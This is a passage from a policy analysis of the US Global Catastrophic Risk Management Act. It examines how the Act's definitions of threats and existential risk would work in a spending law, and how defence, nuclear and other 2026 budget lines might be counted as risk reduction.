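| Catastrophic incident | Extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in one area | No | Strategy and exercise |

A hurricane that wrecks the ports, refineries and power lines along one American coast poses no existential or global catastrophic risk, and it would not have met the definition of a threat in S. 4488. On the plain wording of the Act, it does meet the definition, because it destroys critical infrastructure. A cyberattack that shuts down the national grid for a month meets it too. A conventional attack on American power stations would also qualify, so the definition could cover ordinary air defence.

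A spending duty that borrowed this phrase could cover very large sums. FEMA's Public Assistance grants, which help repair roads, bridges, hospitals and utilities after disasters, came to about $180 billion over five years, according to CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. A government could argue that rebuilding a wrecked substation to a higher standard protects critical infrastructure from the next storm. If auditors accepted that argument for all the grants, they would add $36 billion a year to the total. That is more than a tenth of the $310 billion a year that Jones proposed as minimum spending on the risk from AI, and none of it would be new work on AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

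There are decent reasons for the wider wording. A long failure of electricity, water and transport could plausibly turn a bad event into the collapse of civilisation, and an emergency agency can plan for a blackout more easily than for extinction.

A court might also refuse to call a hurricane a global catastrophic threat because the term includes the word "global", though judges hold firmly to written definitions, as in the Somers case. The committee's report would not help the court much, because it describes S. 4488 with the stricter wording and so does not explain the change, even though the committee published it only ten days before the Act became law.

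### A list that opens with "examples"

The definition of threats ends with examples: nuclear war, severe global pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and threats from emerging technologies. Drafters usually write "means" when a definition is complete and "includes" when it is not. The Act uses both words to define a basic need, which means anything necessary to protect the health, safety and welfare of the civilian population, and includes food, water and shelter. Heating fuel would also count in a cold winter, even though it is not listed, because people would need it to stay healthy and safe.

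If a spending law used a list like the Act's list of threats, every danger on it would qualify without further argument, and a danger missing from it could still qualify under the definition's general words. At most, the list could narrow the definition by leading readers to interpret those words as covering only very large-scale dangers, like all the examples it gives.

The wording of each example therefore matters. Pandemics must be severe and global, and changes to the climate must be sudden and severe, but the Act sets no such condition for asteroid impacts. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organisation RAND carried out for the government under the Act, shows how widely these impacts vary. An object about 30 metres across could devastate a city and arrives about once a century. One of 300 metres could devastate a country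 and arrives about every 100,000 years. It takes an object of about 3,000 metres to cause global devastation, and one arrives roughly every 10 million years.

The example about emerging technologies is even looser, because it covers "intentional or accidental threats" from their use without saying how severe the threats must be. Read alone, it would cover fraud with cloned voices. A careful reader would exclude such fraud, because an example of a severe threat must itself be severe, but a finance ministry that was short of its target might still count spending to prevent it.

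### What the definitions control

The Secretary and the FEMA administrator must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with senior officials from the Pentagon, NASA, the Treasury and other agencies. The Secretary must report to four congressional committees within a year of enactment and every ten years after that. Each report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, analyse the most worrying threats, and forecast how the risk will change over the next ten years. It must also contain a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones.

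The strategy is the part of the Act most likely to lead to spending, and it uses none of the three terms. The U.S. Code requires officials to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the plans that federal agencies follow together in an emergency, explaining how to meet the population's basic needs after a "catastrophic incident". One very bad hurricane could qualify, but the planners must assume a far worse scenario in which several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely inoperable, and the armed forces cannot give much help.

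FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The annex itself has no deadline, so if an administration never adds it, neither of the other deadlines takes effect. S. 4488 as introduced gave the President one year to produce the strategy, but the committee dropped that deadline.

The Act provides no funding, requires no spending, and gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The preceding section of the U.S. Code authorises funds for FEMA, but it belongs to a different law, the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, and covers only 2008 to 2010. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected S. 4488 to cause no direct spending, but did not estimate what agencies would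 need from their annual budgets to carry it out.

S. 4488 would have required one budget figure, the President's proposed budget for keeping essential government functions running during a global catastrophe. Congress dropped this requirement and the proposed interagency committee from the final text.

The Act also has no connection test, because no programme has to qualify for anything. RAND could list arms reduction and missile defence together as measures against nuclear war without anyone having to decide whether both should count.

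### How RAND read the terms

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the first assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. In it, Willis and colleagues quote the Act's definitions and then interpret them, sometimes quite freely.

The RAND team points out that even extinction is hard to define. On one view it happens only when the population reaches zero, while some research sets the line at a small number of survivors, such as 5,000. People might also disagree about whether humanity would have survived if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers. To allow for such disagreements, the team judged each hazard by four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, such as lost health or lost control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but brought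 civil society to a halt could therefore count as a catastrophe. This is a reasonable reading of global catastrophic risk, but the team interpreted existential risk the same way, which goes well beyond the Act's text.

They explain what it means to set back civilisation by borrowing from the Act's definition of a catastrophic incident, which covers casualties, evacuations and disruption of government. This is questionable, because Congress wrote that definition for disasters "in an area". But they also treat the collapse of civilisation as essential to global catastrophic risk, which excludes ordinary disasters. By collapse they mean a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death and economic decline. They then add slower harms, such as those that might build up as AI spreads through critical infrastructure, though these fit awkwardly with "rapid".

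Comparing definitions of global catastrophic risk helps show what the term excludes. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both arguably meet Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths. Civilisation has persisted despite them, and Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk concerns novel events. They also exclude disasters whose effects are national, and note that not every failure that spreads through a system is a global catastrophe.

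RAND's reading makes almost no use of the infrastructure clause, the broadest part of the Act's text. Unlike a finance ministry with a spending target, RAND had no reason to rely on it.

### Why the assessment covered six hazards

The assessment has chapters on AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. These match the Act's examples, except that RAND narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. The department and FEMA had asked for this focus. Willis and colleagues write that the Act "narrowly identified" the six, but the Act lists them as examples and separately requires a comprehensive list of threats. Their reading is understandable, since the Act repeats the same six where it lists the experts the Secretary is to consult.

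RAND's assessment covered six hazards and left out several other candidates. A severe solar storm could disable power grids for long periods and fits the infrastructure clause about as well as any hazard could, but it appears only as a worked example of risk management, with suggestions such as stockpiling high-voltage transformers. The Senate committee had named ecological collapse among current risks, but RAND treated damage to ecosystems as a consequence of the six hazards and gave it no chapter. Permanent totalitarian rule comes up only in the discussion of academic definitions. Willis and colleagues accept that other risks of this kind could emerge at any time and call for continued scanning.

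Although the Act's list of hazards is open, in practice nothing was added to it. Much of the reason is that each added hazard would have meant another chapter for RAND to write. If the law instead required spending on these risks, each added hazard would make more programmes count, so the list would probably grow.

The RAND team also chose not to base their assessment mainly on probabilities, although the Act requires estimates of likelihood. They argue that the evidence on several of the hazards is too limited, and that the hazards arise from processes too different to compare by a single number. They estimate that a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years, but published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. A law that counted only threats above some minimum probability would therefore be very hard to apply to nuclear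 war.

### Pielke's comments

Two weeks after the assessment came out, the science policy writer Roger Pielke Jr. praised it as well done in *Global Existential Risks* and stressed that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. He quotes its finding that no published study suggests a single climate event that would kill 25% of the population, a loss it treats as a possible mark of global catastrophe. That threshold is an academic one that the Act does not use.

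Pielke is right about existential risk as the Act defines it. His summary that climate risks are "local and regional, not global" is slightly overstated, because Willis and colleagues also write that warming of more than 4°C, which they consider less than 1% likely, could have catastrophic outcomes. Congress listed sudden and severe changes to the climate in the Act as an example of a threat, and only Congress can remove it. A spending duty with the same list would therefore keep counting climate programmes even if scientists later concluded that the risk was small.

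Like RAND, Pielke writes that Congress asked for six areas. He would add more topics, and cites his earlier paper, which lists massive solar storms among the catastrophes for which the world is wholly unprepared. A reader commenting on the post regrets that Congress did not include solar storms. The Act does not list them, but its general wording is broad enough to include them.

Pielke would also update the assessment every year or two, but the Act requires a new report only every ten years. AI is a good reason for more frequent updates. In 2024 Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI would lead to global catastrophe in the period they studied. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and the next report is not due until December 2033.

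### What has happened since

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and RAND published its assessment in 2024. Based on public records, neither the department nor FEMA appears to have taken the later steps of publishing the annex or holding the exercise.

Meanwhile FEMA, the agency responsible for them, has been shrinking. In January 2025, President Trump called for dissolving FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The following month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk problems. By February 2026 FEMA had lost about 2,000 employees, according to NPR's *3 big changes are proposed for FEMA* (2026). A draft report from a review council Trump appointed proposed cutting more than 12,000 positions, about half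 the workforce.

The council approved a final report in May 2026 that recommended raising the damage threshold for federal disaster aid by more than 50%, according to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). By the council's count, 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have missed the new threshold. Much of the plan needs approval from Congress. *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that a separate bipartisan bill to overhaul FEMA had reached the hearing stage there in July.

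In September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum on the agency's scope. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) describes the memorandum as "essentially redefining" emergency management. An agency can therefore change how it understands its job by redefining a term in a memo, without Congress changing the statutes.

The council's plan could in principle suit the Act, because an agency with fewer small storms to handle might have more time to prepare for the worst ones. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) describes a FEMA that would concentrate on standards, coordination and "catastrophic support" while state and local governments took the lead. But the Act tells planners to assume that state and local governments have largely stopped working, and a FEMA report found state disaster agencies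 "typically understaffed and underfunded", according to Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*. A strategy that followed the Act would have to rely on the federal staff whom the administration has been cutting.

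## When spending counts as reducing a risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act's definition of existential risk covers only human extinction. A spending law that copied this definition could still cover a huge range of programmes, because the Act has no test of how closely an activity must be connected to reducing the risk.

The definition in the U.S. Code uses the word "potential", which any chance of extinction satisfies, however small. An earlier congressional text used the phrase "the risk of human extinction", which also sets no minimum probability.

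It is doubtful that nuclear war, one of the Act's examples of a threat, could kill everyone. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), James Scouras, a nuclear risk analyst at Johns Hopkins University, finds "simply no credible scenario" in which humans fail to survive. Willis and colleagues are almost as firm about existing arsenals. If attackers hit every city of at least 10 million people with fifty bombs each, all roughly the size of Hiroshima's, worst-case estimates are that less than 165 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs put 750 million to 2.5 billion tonnes there. But the RAND team does not rule extinction out, because a state could build a far larger arsenal or a weapon designed to kill everyone. They also report that specialists put the chance of nuclear war causing extinction by 2100 at 0.55%,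 while people with strong records in forecasting tournaments put it at 0.074%.

Even at the lower figure, nuclear war qualifies under a definition based on potential, so anything that helps prevent it could arguably count. Weapons inspectors help, and so does an embassy in Beijing. The army may help by deterring an attack, in which case so do the factory that builds its trucks and the college that trains the factory's welders. Each link in the chain is real, and the outcome being prevented is still extinction. Courts face a similar problem in negligence cases because every accident has countless causes, and they solve it by deciding which causes are close enough to matter. A spending law needs a similar rule for deciding which spending is close enough to the risk to count.

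### Purpose, effect and share of benefit

Under a purpose test, officials ask what the spending is for. This works well for research whose results nobody can measure yet. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat in Congress, has proposed a bill to fund research on AI systems that might form goals of their own. According to *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, would develop ways to detect and prevent this. Nobody could calculate how far such research lowers the chance of extinction, but the bill makes the purpose of the money clear.

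The purpose test goes wrong when people pursue a good aim by harmful means. Early in the Cold War, US analysts wrongly reported that the Soviet Union had a bigger and better nuclear arsenal than the United States and was pulling further ahead. Their mistake helped drive the early arms race, according to *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. American leaders wanted extra missiles to prevent a Soviet attack, so a purpose test would have counted the spending on them. A defence ministry can also pass the test by adding a sentence about existential risk to its next strategy document.

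Under an effect test, officials ask whether the spending lowers the risk, and by how much. This test can count useful spending under routine budget headings. Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to exchange messages during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so their governments set up a direct written link afterwards. A foreign ministry might pay for such a link from its communications budget, where a purpose test could easily miss it.

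It is hard to decide how large a reduction in risk the law should require. If any reduction is enough, a motorway counts, because it might discourage an invader very slightly by letting tanks reach the border sooner. If the law sets a minimum reduction, it favours large programmes over cost-effective ones. Suppose a $100 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a $50 million programme lowers it by 0.001 points. The large programme reduces the risk ten times as much, but the small one reduces it 200 times as much per dollar.

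The law would therefore need to set a minimum reduction in risk per dollar, but nobody can say how much most nuclear spending reduces the risk. Scouras writes that we often do not know whether a proposed measure, such as cutting arsenals, would raise or lower the overall risk. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that government analysts often study parts of the nuclear problem but rarely the overall risk of nuclear war.

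Under a share-of-benefit test, officials count a programme only if reducing the risk makes up more than, say, half of its total benefit. The test rightly excludes the motorway, which people mostly use for ordinary journeys. But it also excludes a national network for detecting infectious diseases, because most of the network's benefit comes from catching influenza and food poisoning and has nothing to do with extinction. The same network might be the first to notice an engineered virus that could kill billions. A detector that looked only for engineered viruses would pass the test even if it were half as good at finding them.

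The answer also depends on whose lives officials count. Suppose an army brigade does everyday work worth $50 million a year and also lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. At $10 million a life, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a billionth of that is $80 million. Reducing extinction risk accounts for about 60% of the brigade's benefit, so the brigade passes. If officials count only the 340 million or so people in the United States, the same reduction is worth $3.4 million, or about 6% of the benefit, and the brigade fails. If they also counted future generations, it would pass easily. These results depend on the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody could check.

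People who estimate such shares tend to use round fractions. 80,000 Hours assumes that about 250,000 US government employees work on matters broadly related to war between great powers, and that 5% of their effort goes to the worst dangers, which is equivalent to 12,500 people. Its older profile, *Nuclear war*, puts spending on reducing nuclear risk at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while *Nuclear weapons*, also from 80,000 Hours, puts it at around $1 billion. Both figures are "quality-adjusted", which means they give less weight to money that does less good. A tenfold range is tolerable in a careers guide, but in a spending law it could decide whether a government had met its target.

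### The case for counting the armed forces

Armed forces are where a loose connection test would matter most, because they cost so much. The argument for counting them is short:

- War between great powers raises existential risk.
- Armed forces deter such wars.
- Whatever lowers existential risk counts as spending on it.

If all three statements are true, the defence budget counts. This is a serious argument, since many people who study war believe the claims about war and deterrence, and a spending law with a carelessly written connection test would make the remaining statement true.

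### War between great powers as a risk factor

The claim about war relies on the idea of a risk factor, something that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself. Ord explains the idea in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Researchers usually divide existential risk by direct cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Ord suggests also asking how far total existential risk would fall if some background condition disappeared, as a doctor might ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

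Suppose we could guarantee a century without war between great powers. Ord guesses that this would remove about a tenth of the existential risk. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in sixty, far more than the whole risk from asteroids. Contributions to existential risk measured this way need not add up to 100%, because eliminating one leaves less risk to remove by eliminating the next.

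This reasoning makes small effects on war look valuable. A programme that removed a thousandth of the danger from great power war would lower existential risk by one in 60,000. Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction this century at one in 10,000, so the programme would do about as much good as removing a sixth of that risk. A defence ministry could plausibly claim a reduction of a thousandth.

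There is decent evidence that rivalry between great powers makes other dangers worse. 80,000 Hours points out that the global nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the treaty banning them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly obstructed work to strengthen the biological weapons treaty. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a guide for donors, also treats such conflict as a risk factor.

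The size of the contribution is much less certain. 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of a war directly ruining humanity's long-term future in the next century is between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range. Ord's figure of one tenth is also a guess, and it covers any destruction of humanity's potential, so a ministry could not simply apply it to a statute that counts only extinction.

A bigger problem for the ministry is that the risk falls in Ord's example because countries without the threat of war would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A defence ministry keeps the peace by building weapons, which might do nothing for cooperation. 80,000 Hours counts international tension as a risk factor even when no war follows, partly because governments may neglect safety as they race to develop new technology. So a military build-up could make war less likely and still raise existential risk,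 for instance by speeding up a race to build advanced AI.

### Whether armed forces lower the risk

The main evidence for deterrence is that great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945. 80,000 Hours calculates how likely this would be if the risk of war had not fallen. Great powers fought about two wars a century over the past 500 years, which suggests a 2% chance of war in any year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding war for 80 years would be about 20% (0.98^80). The long peace is some evidence that the danger has fallen, but luck could easily explain it. If the danger has fallen, nuclear weapons are only one possible reason, since trade, democracy and international institutions have also spread.

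The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review supported the case for deterrence with a graph showing that wars have killed a smaller share of humanity since 1945 than in any period since 1600. Scouras reports a reanalysis that found the graph "fatally flawed". The graph combined incompatible databases and grouped the years into periods of unequal length, and other researchers could not reproduce it from the source it cited. In the corrected graph, the share of people killed by war since 1945 is comparable to that in many earlier periods. Quiet periods usually follow very large wars anyway. This removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence that deterrence works, though it doesn't prove that deterrence fails.

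Christopher Coyne, an economist at George Mason University, makes another argument against the claim in a book review for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. The book, by Leigh, treats governments as the natural protectors against nuclear war, and Coyne replies that governments alone created the danger. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) similarly observes that humans now cause or aggravate the worst threats to humanity in general. Willis and colleagues note that nuclear war differs from other global catastrophic risks because states deliberately threaten it in order to prevent it. Deterrence requires the danger to be real, so a spending law that counted nuclear weapons would give a government credit for maintaining the hazard the law was meant to reduce.

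A deterrence theorist could reasonably reply that no government can rid the world of nuclear weapons on its own. No nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 treaty that bans them. An American president who scrapped the US arsenal would leave nothing to deter Russia and China from using theirs, which might be more dangerous than the present balance. A country's weapons raise the risk compared with a world where nobody has them, but may well lower it compared with a world where only its rivals do. The second comparison is fairer because a national budget decides only what one country does. Coyne's point about who created the danger therefore does not settle what a government should do now.

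The reply justifies having a deterrent, but not counting every dollar spent on one as reducing risk. Scouras argues that deterrence depends on how many warheads would reach their targets after a surprise attack on the country. That number is the whole arsenal minus the warheads in storage, those the attack would destroy, those that would malfunction, and those enemy defences would stop. In the 1960s US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set the damage needed for deterrence at a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Supporters of minimum deterrence think a few hundred warheads are enough, and point to China, Britain and France. If they are right, money spent beyond that level buys no extra safety, even though the force as a whole may be preventing a war.

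Others think that extra weapons help. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compiled records of past nuclear crises, and an analysis that Scouras co-wrote found that the side with the smaller arsenal was significantly less likely to prevail. The sample is small and the estimates are very uncertain, but Scouras concludes that it is prudent to avoid falling behind. He quotes the former US Defense Secretary James Mattis, who said that "America can afford survival", and many officials argue that the stakes justify having too many weapons rather than too few.

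This argument is unconvincing because too much deterrence can do more harm than wasting money. A rival who sees a bigger arsenal may build one too, and states may choose more dangerous ways of using the weapons they have. Willis and colleagues report that critics of counterforce (attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them) think the weapons it requires would raise the chance of nuclear war unacceptably. An enemy who fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early. 80,000 Hours describes a theory that large arsenals make major wars less likely but smaller wars more likely, and make the worst possible war worse. It calls the overall effect on existential risk ambiguous, which seems right on present evidence.

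The effect is less ambiguous if the law counts only extinction. Willis and colleagues use a calculation by the physicist Bernard Feld to show that about 60,000 ground explosions, each releasing a megaton of energy from fission, would cover all the world's land with lethal fallout. The superpowers' Cold War factories could have made that many such weapons, although most of the warheads they built were much smaller. Extinction by nuclear war seems to require arsenals far bigger or deadlier than today's. Agreements that keep arsenals small therefore directly reduce the risk of extinction, and extra warheads, if they affect that risk at all, increase it. The case for counting a bigger arsenal as risk reduction is weaker under an extinction-only law than under a law about global catastrophe.

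Armed forces can also raise risks unrelated to nuclear weapons. Coyne notes that the Pentagon is one of the world's largest producers of greenhouse gases, and cites the economic historian Robert Higgs, who found that governments tend to keep much of the power they take in emergencies. If a statute lists permanent tyranny as an outcome, a large security apparatus could make that outcome more likely. A ministry that claims credit for deterrence should subtract these effects, though it seems unlikely that any would.

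### The step that a legislature controls

Historians and strategists will not settle the dispute over deterrence in time for a budget. But the people who draft the law choose whether to accept the last step in the argument, that any spending that lowers the risk counts. They can reject it without deciding whether the other two claims are true.

If spending on the armed forces counts because it lowers existential risk indirectly, almost all other government spending would count too, which is a strong reason to reject the argument. Ord calls something that lowers existential risk in a general way a "security factor" and suggests better education as a possible example, so spending on schools could count. Trade and democracy may also reduce the chance of war, so subsidies for exporters would have a claim.

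Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of risk factors needs careful handling, because people might use it to justify generic work on things that everyone already values, at the expense of neglected work on particular dangers. Great power war could be a large risk factor and still be a poor use of extra money, because so many things already affect it that more of it does very little. 80,000 Hours roughly guesses that reducing the chance of such a war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount.

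In arguing for the AI bill, Rep. Sherman's office writes that the country is spending "trillions of dollars to defend ourselves from the Chinese and the Russians" and should start spending "a few million" on defence against an AI system that may be more dangerous. The office doesn't say what period the trillions cover, and it overstates its case when it also claims that virtually nobody works on catastrophic AI risk. But the contrast makes sense only if military defence and protection against AI are counted separately. If a loose legal definition counted both as spending on existential risk, the trillions would already qualify. A few million dollars for AI research would make no visible difference to the total, and the government would have no legal reason to spend them.

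Leaving the army out of the total only prevents the government from using military spending to show that it has done something about engineered pandemics or AI. It does not cut the army's budget or imply that the army is useless. The omission therefore looks less arbitrary than a defence ministry might claim, even though the army may be the most important protection against nuclear war. The ministry would have a fairer complaint if the treasury paid for the new duty by cutting defence spending, since the law might then weaken deterrence to fund something less effective.

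### Sorting the military budget

Rejecting the general argument does not mean excluding everything that a defence ministry does. Some of its work is aimed squarely at preventing nuclear war. Willis and colleagues sort the approaches to each hazard by the point at which they act. Their list for nuclear war is the nearest thing to an official menu under the Act:

- To make war less likely, reduce international tensions and the number and power of nuclear weapons.
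- To stop weapons from reaching their targets, use counterforce attacks and active defences against aircraft and missiles.
- To limit the damage from weapons that do explode, build shelters, evacuate people and spread out likely targets.
- To recover, stockpile food and medical supplies and plan how government would continue.

Willis and colleagues write that the ways of limiting damage, including missile defence and counterforce, appear to be costly and of uncertain value. A ministry with a target to meet could still present this list as proof that these two reduce existential risk, although the table shows only how each approach would work if it succeeded. The table also puts fewer weapons and more weapons in the same column, so a law that credited both could reward a government for cutting its arsenal and then for building it up again.

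The three tests give different answers for the main items in a military budget.

| Item | Is its purpose to prevent catastrophe? | Does it lower the risk? | Share of benefit from lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead security | Yes | Almost certainly | High |
| Early warning | Partly | Yes if it prevents false alarms; perhaps not if it speeds up launch | High |
| Arms control verification | Yes | Probably | Very high |
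| Missile defence | Partly | Disputed | Mixed |
| Nuclear deterrent | Yes, by its owners' account | Disputed, especially for extra warheads | Mixed |
| Conventional forces | Mostly not | Disputed | Low, unless tiny effects on extinction risk get a huge value |

Warhead security means the guards, locks and codes that keep people from stealing a weapon or firing one without authority. This item is the easiest to accept as risk reduction because it is hard to see how better locks could make war more likely. One stolen bomb would probably not cause a global catastrophe by itself, but Scouras argues that small nuclear wars belong in the analysis because they make larger ones more likely.

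Spending on early warning is harder to classify because the same satellites and radars can be used in ways that lower or raise the risk of war. Leaders would probably have no more than tens of minutes' warning of a missile attack, and several states keep weapons ready to launch within minutes of an order. Faulty computers and satellites have caused close calls, although 80,000 Hours notes that these have become rarer as the equipment has improved. Spending on more reliable sensors lowers the chance that a false alarm starts a war, but spending on launching faster after an alarm could raise it, particularly if the military uses AI systems that behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. A single budget line called "early warning" could pay for both, so officials would have to split it.

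Verification spending pays for the inspectors, sensors and analysts needed to check whether states are keeping their promises about weapons. Its purpose is clear and it has few other uses. Scouras's doubt about whether smaller arsenals are safer applies to treaties that cut weapons, but much less to accurate knowledge of what the other side has. The imaginary Soviet lead of the early Cold War shows how expensive bad information can be. The amounts are small, however, and may shrink further, because inspectors need an agreement to work under and New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range weapons, ran only until February 2026.

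Missile defence is probably purely protective against a single missile launched by accident, but it can backfire against a large nuclear power. If deterrence depends on how many warheads would get through, a country whose rival builds better defences needs more warheads to keep the same deterrent. Scouras calls replacing deterrence with widely deployed missile defences an untested gamble. Defences against conventional missiles also use much of the same equipment, so how much of the spending concerns nuclear war is debatable.

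Strategists disagree even about shelters. Some argue that staying vulnerable makes a country's deterrence more credible, because a population with good shelters might look ready to fight. Food stockpiles are easier to justify, since people could use them after a nuclear war, a supervolcano eruption or an asteroid impact.

The nuclear deterrent passes a purpose test because every nuclear power describes its arsenal as a way of preventing attack. This is a good reason not to rely on a purpose test alone. Under an effect test, the result depends on whether officials assess the whole arsenal or one additional warhead. If the law didn't specify which, the ministry could choose the comparison that favored its spending.

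Conventional forces cost the most and have the weakest claim to count as reducing existential risk. RAND's *Passive Defenses in Major War* (2025), a newsletter on protecting troops and equipment from attack, does argue that such protection can help deter a future war between major powers, so a government might reasonably spend more on it. But the same forces also patrol borders, train allies, help after floods and fight small wars, and no budget document separates the share of a soldier's salary that pays for deterring a major power from the share that pays for this other work.

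## One national budget counted under four definitions

The US budget for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) shows how much money depends on these classifications. That year is the latest for which Congress has passed full-year funding. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm article, the 2027 bills were still unfinished in early December and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. This example assumes that the United States had to spend 1% of GDP on reducing the defined risk, the share that Hillebrandt proposed by analogy with other targets.

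The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reports in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that federal debt held by the public is $32,095 billion for 2026, or 100.6% of GDP. GDP is therefore about $31.9 trillion, and the government would owe 1% of that, or $319 billion. That equals 37% of the $857 billion that CBO reports Congress appropriated for all non-defence programmes that year, which excludes benefits such as Social Security that mostly run under permanent laws.

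### What the armed forces cost

CBO puts defence funding at $903 billion for 2026, nearly three times the size of the duty. According to *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, the United States will spend more than 3.0% of its GDP on defence this year by NATO's measure.

Other official and unofficial totals differ widely. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the main defence funding law, gives $838.7 billion, a total that excludes most nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* gives $890.6 billion, the amount Congress authorised in the annual defence policy law. Liang and Flatoff's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) gives $1.05 trillion.

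Most of the difference between that last figure and CBO's comes from one law. In July 2025 Congress used budget reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for tax and spending bills, to give defence another $156.2 billion. According to CRS's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, the Pentagon's share is legally 2025 money that it may commit until the end of fiscal 2029. CBO therefore records it in 2025, while Liang and Flatoff count it in 2026. In May 2025 the Pentagon planned to spend $119.3 billion of its share in 2026, but in February 2026 it announced that it would spend all $152.3 billion by the end of that year.

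A government with a spending duty could assign this money to whichever year it fell short. The $156.2 billion is almost half of what it would owe, and the gap between the lowest and highest defence totals is about two-thirds of it. A law that referred only to "defence spending" would not settle which of these figures to use.

### Ten lines and how to classify them

The table below sorts ten budget lines by outcome and by connection test. The classifications are this report's own illustration, and no government body has adopted them.

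The four outcomes run from narrow to wide. "Extinction" uses the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act's definition of existential risk. "Unrecoverable loss" adds permanent tyranny and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. "Global harm" uses the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk. "Infrastructure failure" uses the Act's wider definition of a threat, as codified in the U.S. Code, which includes failures of critical infrastructure. Each outcome includes the narrower ones, so a programme that qualifies under one also qualifies under every wider one.

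The loose effect test counts the whole cost of any programme that plausibly lowers the chance of the outcome, however slightly. The strict purpose test counts a programme only if its main purpose is to prevent the outcome or help people survive it.

| Budget line | 2026 amount | Narrowest outcome at which it counts, loose effect test | Narrowest outcome at which it counts, strict purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
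| National defence, total | $903 billion | Extinction | Never, apart from the three military lines below |
| Nuclear weapons | $63 billion | Extinction | Global harm |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | $4 billion (assumed) | Extinction | Global harm |
| Missile defence and warning | $18 billion | Extinction | Infrastructure failure |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | $20 billion (assumed) | Extinction | Global harm |
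| Planetary defence at NASA | $0.5 billion (assumed) | Extinction | Extinction |
| Climate mitigation | $20 billion (assumed) | Extinction | Global harm |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | $10 billion (assumed) | Unrecoverable loss | Infrastructure failure |
| Continuity of government | $5 billion (assumed) | Unrecoverable loss | Unrecoverable loss |
| Government work on AI safety | $0.5 billion (assumed) | Extinction | Extinction |

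Sums marked "assumed" are round numbers chosen for illustration, not official figures. Several of these activities have no single line in the federal budget. For instance, health, agriculture and defence agencies all work on biodefence, and part of the money for continuity of government is secret. The assumed sums are meant to err on the high side, so the strict test probably leaves a smaller gap here than it would in practice.

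The nuclear figure adds up programmes that Liang and Flatoff and the CRS list separately. It includes $11.0 billion for Columbia-class submarines and their suppliers, $10.1 billion for the B-21 bomber, $5.3 billion for the Sentinel land-based missile and $2 billion for a new sea-launched cruise missile. The Department of Energy accounts for another $38.2 billion. The total is $66.6 billion, but the table counts $4 billion of that under nonproliferation instead.

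This figure is rough because it leaves out the cost of crewing and maintaining the missiles and submarines already in service, but includes the clean-up of old weapons sites and a bomber that will also carry conventional bombs. The cruise missile's $2 billion is doubtful too. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to spend $458 million on it, and Liang and Flatoff point out that the published breakdown does not add up to the new total and seems to describe several years of work.

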